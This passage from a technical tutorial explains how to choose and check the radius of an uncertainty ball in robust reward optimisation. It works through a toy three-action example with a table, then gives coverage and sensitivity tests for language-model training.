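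### Sweeping the radius

Before estimating a radius, it helps to know which radii would change the plan. The table shows this for the running example with an ℓ1 ball and a planner that protects value. The last three columns show what each policy earns if the estimate is right, if action 1 is really worth 0.6, and if action 1 is the lava.

| Radius δ | Policy | Guaranteed return | Estimate right | Action 1 worth 0.6 | Action 1 is lava |
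|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 − δ | 1.00 | 0.60 | −10 |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.9 − δ/2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −4.6 |
| Above 1.4 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2 − δ)/3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | −3.0 |

The policy changes only at the two radii found earlier, and above 1.4 the estimate has no influence on it. The designer therefore doesn't need a precise radius. Radii of 0.3 and 1.3 give the same policy, although the guaranteed return falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The designer does need to know whether the total error could plausibly exceed 0.2. The pilot above found an error of 0.4, which would be enough reason to hedge.

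The sweep also shows a limit of the ℓ1 ball. If action 1 is badly overrated, the best policy is to take action 2 every time, which earns 0.8 in both of the last two columns, but no radius produces that policy. A designer who suspects action 1 in particular has to change the shape of the ball, for instance by giving that action a larger margin of error.

### Checks after training

A nearly uniform policy is a sign that the radius is too large. Uniformity over all possible strings is hard to measure for a language model, so a more practical test is to compare the cautious policy's estimated reward with that of the model before training. If the cautious policy's estimated reward is lower, the ball is probably so large that the estimate no longer guides the policy.

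The designer should also look at the worst-case reward, which the inner minimisation already produces. At δ = 1.0, the worst reward for an even split between actions 1 and 2 can be (0, 0.8, 0.2). If no plausible mistake by annotators or the reward model could make action 1 worthless, the planner is giving up return to guard against a reward that nobody could have meant. With a language model, the designer can read the sampled responses whose rewards the adversary changes most. With an ensemble, the worst case is a set of weights on the models, and if one model has nearly all the weight, it is determining the plan.

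Halving and doubling the radius shows how much the plan depends on it. If the policy stays the same, the radius may be in the middle of a wide range that gives the same policy, as 0.5 is in the running example, and that is reassuring. But the ball may also be unable to change the policy at any radius, as with an ℓ∞ ball and a planner that protects value, or a KL ball around a single estimate. Trying a very large radius tells these cases apart. If the policy still doesn't change, the ball isn't providing any protection.

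The most direct test of coverage uses reward models that were not used to build the ball, preferably trained on different data from different annotators. The designer computes the policy's advantage over a baseline under each model and counts how often it falls below the guaranteed advantage. Suppose the ball is meant to cover the intended reward 95% of the time, and the policy falls short under 4 of 20 held-out models. If the models' errors were independent and coverage were really 95%, the chance of 4 or more failures would be below 2%, so the ball is probably too small or the wrong shape.

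Passing this test is weaker evidence, because held-out models may share flaws with the estimate. An evaluator also stops being independent once the designer has used it to choose the radius, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. A better test is to sample responses from the trained policy and have people judge them, or a program check them where answers are verifiable. If the errors on those responses are larger than the radius allows, the designer can add the new judgements to the reward model's training data, enlarge the ball and train again.
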